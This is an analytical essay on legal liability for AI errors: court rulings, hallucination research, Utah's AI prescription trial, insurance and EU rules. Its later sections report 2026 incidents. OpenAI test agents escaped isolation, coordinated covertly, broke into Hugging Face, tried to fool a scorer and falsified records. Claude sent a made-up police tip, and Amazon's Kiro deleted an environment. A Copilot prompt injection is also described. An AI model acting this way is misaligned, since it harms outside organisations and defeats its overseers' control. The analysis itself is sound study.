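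The main dispute was over whose statement the overview was. The court held that it was Google's, because the AI had used its own wording and headings and added claims missing from the sources, and because only Google controls the algorithms. Google argued that users know AI output needs checking and can follow the links. The court answered that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone treated them as unreliable.

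This is nearly the opposite of Cason's view of warnings. But the Georgia journalist had seen several, while the Munich court found that the overview gave readers no hint it might be wrong.

Google also argued that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that it had not substantiated this. The judges thought Google could at least compare an overview with its source pages. They were willing to consider a duty to check that begins only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained on 2 February, and a similar text appeared on 10 February. A later version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because the output varies and nobody could rule out a return of the old claims.

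Comparing overviews with their linked sources, as the court had in mind, would also flag many correct answers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites tests by the startup Oumi in which 91 percent of answers were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56 percent of those correct answers. About 51 of every 100 overviews would therefore be correct and still fail the comparison. Checking overviews only after complaints would avoid flagging most of these, since few people complain about correct statements.

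The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the ruling. He estimates in *AI and Liability* (2026) that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on a 10 percent error rate and 5 trillion searches a year. This estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. He also argues that companies should answer for AI as they would for human writers. This is a sensible starting point, but American law does not make a newspaper pay for every false sentence by a careful reporter, so the analogy would have helped OpenAI against Walters.

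Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court had taken a different view in a trademark and unfair-competition case, reasoning that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender, and the case was still in progress in June.

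### What a plaintiff gains by calling a chatbot a product

Two days after the Walters ruling, Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) go ahead. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

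Calling the chatbot a product can spare a plaintiff from proving carelessness, one of the points on which Walters lost. It also weakens the company's defence that it warned users, because a warning does not always excuse a design that the maker could have made safer. It can expose suppliers to claims as well. Conway let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product.

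The label would not have helped Moffatt or Walters. Product liability mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, whereas Moffatt complained of an expensive ticket and Walters of a false accusation. It is also hard to apply when the alleged defect is a false sentence. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A US appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court considered charts different from the book because they were like a compass. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms could plausibly be compared to either the book or the charts. Someone poisoned after relying on it would probably have a stronger claim about how the company trained it than about the false sentence itself.

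### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The researchers considered using this model to sort statements, calling a statement valid if the model gave it a high enough probability and invalid otherwise. They proved that, apart from some correction terms, the model generates errors at least twice as often as it missorts statements from an even mix of valid and invalid ones.

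The sorting is easy where the facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, but very hard for birthdays, because a person's name doesn't reveal the date. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Turing's idea that the number of things seen exactly once can be used to estimate how much has not been seen at all. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

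A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know". The second stage of training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, often discourages this. Most leading tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns none, so a model tuned to do well on these tests should always guess.

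The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, and would do better to abstain.

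When OpenAI published the paper, it also compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

When a model confidently gives a wrong birthday, the error is hard to call a malfunction, because nothing has broken and the model is doing what its training rewarded. The error does resemble a mistake. The model had no reason to prefer one date over another, but a careful person would have admitted to guessing. The error may also be evidence of a design defect. Under the risk-utility test, a plaintiff would point to a different way of grading answers and ask what would be lost by using it. In OpenAI's comparison, the more cautious model gave 2 fewer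 right answers per 100 questions and 49 fewer wrong ones. The models differed in more than their grading, so the comparison shows only that a model can give far fewer wrong answers while losing few right ones.

Both labels can therefore be correct, because one describes the answer and the other describes the training. "Design defect" is more useful, since changing the grading could affect every answer the model gives, while correcting a wrong birthday fixes only that birthday. The explanation fits some false outputs better than others. The Munich overview combined real pages about different companies, which looks more like misreading than guessing a missing fact.

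The paper also complicates the ruling in Walters, which came out a few months earlier. Cason treated false outputs as something that remained despite a developer's careful efforts, but some may remain because developers keep rewarding guesses. A future plaintiff could ask why developers do this. A developer might reply that the whole industry grades models this way. In American negligence law, industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. Walters himself would still have lost on the other two grounds.

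### Utah's trial of an AI prescriber

Medicine has a much more developed standard of care than chatbots do. In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic now uses AI to do a small part of a doctor's job, deciding whether to renew prescriptions a clinician has already written. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that patients pay $4. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

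The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one extension possible. The state promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI approved, if that doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients keep every right to sue. A doctor who makes a serious mistake can normally expect both a lawsuit and a complaint to the licensing authorities, and the agreement largely removes the licensing complaint. But the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is somewhat like suspending a licence.

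A patient has to prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the trial also excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring. Yet the list attached to the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose users normally have periodic blood tests.

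Doctors review the AI's decisions in three phases. They check renewals for the first 250 patients before anything goes to a pharmacy, review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they have been sent, and then sample 5 to 10 percent each month. The first phase is too small to rule out rare but serious errors. If the AI approved a dangerous renewal for one patient in 500, there would be a 61 percent chance that the first 250 patients included no such case. Over all 1,250 patients, the chance falls to 8 percent. In the third phase, at least nine in ten dangerous renewals would fall outside the doctors' sample, although a pharmacist would still see each one and could refer it to a doctor.

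Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often reviewing doctors agreed with it. This gives Utah the total number of decisions, which the FDA's device reports lack. The company must also report any harm it learns of.

The 99.2 percent accuracy figure in Doctronic's proposal comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits, not renewals. It means that the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in about 496 visits. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy because the clinician may be wrong. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's 36.1 percent of the time.

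About three months into the trial, doctors were still approving every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its AI's disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit.

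Doctors' organisations were less comfortable. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reported that the board wanted the trial suspended and said the state should have consulted it first. The state refused. By October it had agreed to trials with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026) described Doctronic as still testing on 27 October, just after the original 12 months ran out, so the state had presumably extended the agreement.

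### A doctor's defensible error of judgment

A doctor is not negligent merely because a decision turned out badly. In *Nestorowich v. Ricotta* (2002), New York's highest court said that judges should tell juries about the error-of-judgment defence only when there is evidence that the doctor chose among several medically acceptable options. The defence does not cover a doctor who failed to gather the facts. In *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1981), Britain's House of Lords held that an "error of judgment" can be negligent, depending on whether a competent doctor taking ordinary care could have made it.

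Suppose a patient asks to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The patient feels well but last had a blood test 13 months ago. One careful doctor might renew for 30 days and order a test, while another might insist on the test first. If the first doctor's patient then became ill and sued, the doctor's defence could well succeed. It would fail if the doctor had never asked about blood tests.

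Suppose Doctronic's AI approves the same renewal. A court could ask whether a competent doctor might have done so on the same information, but it would first have to decide which information counts. The patient's regular doctor has the full medical record, while the AI may have only the patient's answers and a prescription history. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the trial should depend on access to those records, partly by looking at what doctors usually see when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair if many doctors renew without opening the record, but less convincing if the missing record would have shown a high potassium result from last month.

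Doctronic's own safeguards leave little room for the defence. Under the agreement, the AI must pass a case to a doctor if it is clinically complex, falls outside established guidelines or raises a safety concern. These rules cover most close calls, where competent doctors might reasonably differ, so the AI is not supposed to decide them alone. A patient's lawyer could argue that the lisinopril renewal was wrong even if a doctor could have defended it, because the AI should have referred the case to a doctor. The renewal would then be a malfunction, because the AI departed from its specification.

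It may also be harder to establish why the system made a choice. The agreement requires a log of every decision point, which is more than many doctors write down for a routine renewal. But a doctor can be questioned about what they considered, while a language model's explanation may not match the process that produced its decision. The log would be good evidence of what the system asked and what the patient answered, but weaker evidence that the system weighed the alternatives.

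### Insurance for mistakes and insurance for malfunctions

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI. Company officials say the policy is meant to hold the system to a standard comparable to a human clinician's, according to Medical Economics. Malpractice insurance normally pays when the insured is legally liable for careless professional work, so it follows the test for a mistake. One careless prescription renewal could therefore trigger a payment.

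Other insurers sell cover based on the test for a malfunction. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that the startup Armilla had launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent, for example, but a single wrong answer would not be enough.

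If the AI renewed a prescription and the patient came to harm, the two kinds of policy could give four results.

| | A careful clinician would have avoided the error | A careful clinician might have made the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy at the promised level** | Malpractice cover pays | Neither pays |
| **Accuracy below the promised level** | Both could pay | Performance cover could pay |

A company with only performance cover is uninsured for losses in the top left cell. The Financial Times noted that Armilla's policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. But the tribunal never asked about the chatbot's overall accuracy, and would presumably have ordered the airline to pay Moffatt even if every other customer had received a correct answer. At 95 percent accuracy, 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and each customer who received one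 might have a claim that the policy would not cover. At 85 percent, 150 are wrong, and the contract has to state whether it covers all of them or only the additional 100.

The existence of malpractice insurance does not settle who should buy it. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a Newsweek conference that health care providers are still liable in most states when an AI tool contributes to harm, and that hospitals and AI developers are in a "standoff" over responsibility for AI agents. He saw Doctronic's malpractice policy as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some of the responsibility. The American Medical Association wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. That would usually be the company when no doctor has reviewed a prescription renewal.

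The two kinds of insurer also need different evidence to set a price. A performance insurer can test the model before agreeing to the promised level of performance, and test it again afterward. Doctronic's malpractice insurer has to predict how often a court would find an AI's prescription renewal careless, with almost no past claims to base the prediction on.

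## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription, refuse it or pass it to a doctor. An AI agent usually has far more freedom, because it carries out a task by choosing a series of actions, such as running code or filling in web forms. A developer can limit those actions but cannot list everything the agent must not do. In 2026, agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their limits during tests and reached other organisations' computer systems. Many of the OpenAI agents had noted in their written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, that this was outside their task, so neither "mistake" nor "malfunction" describes their behaviour very well.

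### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, some of them found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

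Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

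The design of the test helps explain the attack. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task.

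The agents continued after obtaining flags because they had read a research paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They then spent much of their effort looking for a way to fool this scorer, and hoped to find information about it in Hugging Face's systems. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, although an AI classified their motives and the investigators had little time to check its work. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flags themselves. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

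### OpenAI's explanation and California's

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described the agents' behaviour as misaligned, meaning it conflicted with what the company wanted. It identified four patterns: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI thinks the training may have reinforced the cheating.

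The company also admitted that it had not given the agents under test the safeguards it applies to its public products, or run the monitors that read agents' reasoning. It estimated that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though the July version might have done worse. In late May, one internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarised the company as concluding that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

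On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told investigators there had been more than 80.

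OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a poor defence against the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because OpenAI had more reason to expect the problem if every lab knew about it.

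The two explanations differ mainly in whether they emphasize the models and how OpenAI trained them ("misalignment") or the company's decisions about testing ("inadequate safeguards"). California can succeed without showing what any agent knew. Its complaint still describes models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", because a company that knows its models do this has a stronger duty to contain them, so the misalignment label does little to excuse OpenAI.

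The financial penalties may be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently, but the state also wants orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests models, and those are likely to matter more than the penalties.

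### A false tip and a deleted environment

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

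In a report published on 9 October, Anthropic described other "unintended" actions. Some Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers, and some had worked around restrictions to reach data offered only for a fee. The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, although the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

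Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". This explanation attributes the event to a gap in the instructions. It is accurate but incomplete, and a false tip in a murder case could reasonably count as destructive. Anthropic could close the gap by adding a line about forms, but a person with the same instructions would have known not to invent a witness statement. The company went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

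Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, more than 11 weeks after it was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had earlier reported that some lawyers argued the EU's AI Act exempts research, which might cover tests of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

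In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service in December 2025. Engineers had let the tool make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured the access controls and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

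The access controls explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. A careless engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but the company would presumably then have examined the engineer's judgment as well as the permissions. Calling the incident "user error" gives nobody a reason to examine how readily Kiro deletes things. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which should help with any tool.

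### Misalignment as a third category

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), classifies a harmful output as a mistake if the AI system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend. Its example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. If the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, the paper calls it misalignment.

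In DeepMind's sense, an error is a mistake if the system did not know any better, whether the error is absurd or excusable. This differs from the usual test of reasonableness. Even the X-ray program with corrupted memory would have made a mistake in this sense, because it did not know about the tumour it missed.

The older labels, "mistake" and "malfunction", do not cover misalignment. Suppose an X-ray program detects a tumour but reports "normal" because its training rewarded it for limiting follow-up scans. The program did not misread the image, and nothing in it has broken. Training it on more pictures of tumours would not help, because it can already detect them.

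DeepMind separates mistakes from misalignment because they need different remedies. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, gradual release and automatic checks on an agent's actions. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training, as well as limiting the system's access and monitoring it closely, as an employer would with an untrusted employee. Ordinary tests may miss misalignment because a system that can tell what its developer wants can do it while the developer is watching.

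The difficulty is the word "know", which Shah and colleagues admit they use very broadly. They include cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias, or where training has taught it to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and a harmful action is good. One of their examples of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers it knows to be incorrect. A chatbot that invents a birthday might therefore be misaligned if something inside it registers that the date is a guess, and mistaken if nothing does, though the user would see the same wrong date in both cases.

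The Hugging Face attack involved both. Many agents recognised that they had no permission to attack the company, which makes it misalignment. They were also wrong about the scorer, which was a mistake, and without that mistake they would probably have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone. But correcting it would only have led them to cheat more quietly. (Shah and colleagues expect such mixtures and say that their categories overlap.)

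The false tip is harder to classify. Claude could not have seen anyone near the crime scene, so the statement was false. But Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks, and it may have treated the form as part of an exercise and assumed no detective would read it. If so, it made a mistake about the form, like someone who pulls a real fire alarm thinking it is part of a drill. If it recognized that real police would receive the tip, the case looks like misalignment. The text of the tip doesn't show which explanation is right.

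### What written reasoning can establish

The evidence that the OpenAI agents knew their limits comes mostly from their written reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same, and concluded, "We should continue." These statements are good evidence because the agents wrote them before or during the attack, when they had no investigator to persuade.

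The agents' reasoning may even be more reliable than the record of their actions. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their commands and the results. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though every case they found was a small and obvious test. The agents showed no similar interest in disguising their reasoning.

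There are still several reasons for caution. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. The check on whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended also covered only 10 to 30 of about 1,300 transcripts. The three people who investigated the attack had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in it. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

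The absence of written reasoning is much weaker evidence than its presence. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. This could mean that the agents had no such aim, that they did not write it down, or that the search missed it. Similarly, a model that wrote nothing about its limits might have been unaware of them or might have ignored them without comment.

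An agent's knowledge could also change during the attack. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. It probably still knew, in DeepMind's broad sense, that the attack was against OpenAI's wishes, though in a narrower sense it was mistaken about who could give permission. The change is clear from its reasoning, but we cannot determine from that reasoning which sense of "know" to use.

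Researchers could get better evidence by running the same tasks again with one added sentence stating that all outside systems are off limits. If the attacks stopped, that would suggest that the agents had misunderstood their limits, but if the attacks continued, misalignment would be the better explanation. OpenAI ran a similar experiment, repeating the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This result is encouraging about the safeguards, but OpenAI changed too many things at once to show what the agents had understood. Outsiders could not run a cleaner version on the research model because OpenAI did not give Wijk and colleagues access to it.

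### Analysing an incident without a single label

Ezell and colleagues propose a way to analyse incidents without having to settle what a system knew. They borrow from methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error, and look for three kinds of cause.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled its inputs, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They stress that these are observable flaws in behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind.

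Applied to the Hugging Face attack, the framework gives something like this.

| Kind of cause | What happened | What OpenAI could change |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training may have reinforced cheating, and agents trained to work in teams also did so when OpenAI meant them to work alone | Reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken |
| Contextual factors | Some tasks were impossible, some agents could run for days, and a shared service let them contact each other | Remove or mark impossible tasks, and isolate the agents properly |
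| Cognitive errors: understanding | Agents misjudged the scorer, and some took another agent's message for permission | Train agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources |
| Cognitive errors: decision-making | Agents continued after noting that the attack was outside their task | Monitor their reasoning and stop them at that point |

Each row suggests a different repair, and OpenAI has announced work on most of these repairs. Under the same approach, Amazon's explanation is incomplete. Amazon cited excessive permissions, which are a contextual factor on the list, but the choice to delete the environment would be a separate decision-making error.

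The framework covers an agent's design, its circumstances and its errors, but managers' decisions, which are central to the Hugging Face case, do not fit easily under any of these. OpenAI's managers restarted its tests within days of the July outage, although one of the company's teams had seen the warning signs in May. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation as a whole, and adding them back would help investigators. The framework also does not determine how much each cause contributed, so a court would still have to decide who should pay.

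### The records and who holds them

To find causes of these kinds, investigators need records that the public rarely sees. Ezell and colleagues list three groups.

| Records | What they can show | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: instructions, web pages and messages the agent read, its reasoning and its actions | What the agent had in front of it and how it responded | The developer, or the business that deployed the agent |
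| System documentation: training methods, changes between versions, settings, and access to the model itself | Whether a change in training or software introduced the behaviour | The developer |
| Tool information: versions, permissions, errors and stored data | What the agent could reach, and whether a tool failed | The developer, the tool's provider or the user |

They illustrate the problem with a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make it reveal private data. They could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. In DeepMind's terms, the first would be a mistake and the second would probably be misalignment. Only Microsoft had the logs that might show which had happened.

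After the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with unusually good access, working with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Their inquiry had aims similar to those of a no-blame investigation, but OpenAI decided which dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour originated in training or how good OpenAI's safeguards were. METR had wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

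California says it received much less, and its complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. A coalition of 15 states led by Iowa had separately written to ask the company to preserve all relevant records, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Hugging Face has its own server records, which are especially valuable because neither OpenAI nor its agents created them.

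Records also have to be kept until somebody knows to look for them. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept users' inputs and Claude's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. The police learned of the Philadelphia tip after 81 days. Because the tip came from Anthropic's own test, the company still had the model's instructions and could explain what had happened. If a customer's agent had sent the tip and nobody had noticed, the default period would have ended about seven weeks before the police learned of it.

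### Negligence and harm that care could not prevent

In autumn 2026, senior figures in the Trump administration argued that existing liability law would control AI companies better than new rules would. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks among the supporters. But legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, and that existing law may be too weak to deal with rogue agents. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, a new White House task force told developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models".

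Negligence, which depends on whether a party took reasonable care, fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well. OpenAI has identified precautions it could have taken, such as running monitors it already had, and one of its teams had seen the warning signs weeks earlier. To find negligence, a court would not need to decide whether the agents were mistaken or misaligned.

A harder case would be an agent that attacks outsiders even though its developer monitored it well, isolated it properly and saw no warning signs. Suppose a test has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 million of damage to other companies. Monitoring costs $1 million and reduces the chance to 1 percent, so it prevents an expected loss of $4 million. A developer that skips the monitoring is careless, but one that pays for it has probably taken reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing even if the damage occurred. The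 other companies would bear the remaining expected loss of $1 million from a test they never agreed to.

Strict liability would move that loss to the developer, affecting both which tests it runs and how carefully it runs them. If the developer pays only for monitoring, it gains from running any test worth more than $1 million to it, but if it also has to pay for the remaining damage, the test must be worth more than $2 million. Negligence law is poor at influencing which tests developers run, because courts usually ask how carefully someone did something and seldom whether they should have done it at all.

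A reasonable objection to this is that tests of this kind are partly for the public's benefit. OpenAI was trying to find out how dangerous its models were before deciding on safeguards. A developer facing strict liability might test less, or disclose less of what went wrong. A duty to report incidents would reduce the risk of less disclosure. The risk of less testing could be serious if companies released models without testing them, but they would then face claims for the damage those models did in public.

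American law offers no obvious route to strict liability here. Product liability generally applies to products that a company sells or distributes, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was neither for sale nor available to the public. The state attorneys general complained about the safety of OpenAI's "products" in a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), but that was a demand for action, not a legal ruling. Courts also impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain highly dangerous even when people take care. A court could add tests of powerful hacking agents to that list. Strict liability would be easier to justify for agents that can break into other companies' systems than for agents that fill in web forms.

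When a customer uses an agent, both the customer and the developer influence what it does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do. If a coding agent deleted a customer's live system, the developer could point to the permissions the customer had granted, as Amazon did with its own engineers, and the customer could point to the agent's decision to delete. Both causes would be real, and a court could divide the loss between the two parties. If only the developer could be liable, customers would have less reason to restrict what their agents can access.

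## European liability and reporting rules that use the word malfunction

Two European laws use the word "malfunction" without defining it. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a person harmed by an "obvious malfunction" of a product doesn't have to prove the product was defective. The AI Act requires companies to report certain serious harms that follow from an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system.

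### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules. Like its predecessor, it imposes strict liability, so a manufacturer may have to pay even if it was careful.

Lawyers had long disputed whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new directive does cover it, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. The new directive would not have helped Jake Moffatt, whose loss was the extra money he paid for an Air Canada ticket, or Hugging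 Face, which is a company.

The directive may not help people who rely on a chatbot's false statement either, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old rules, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is software and therefore a product, but a court might still treat its false answer as information, much as the American court did with the mushroom encyclopedia.

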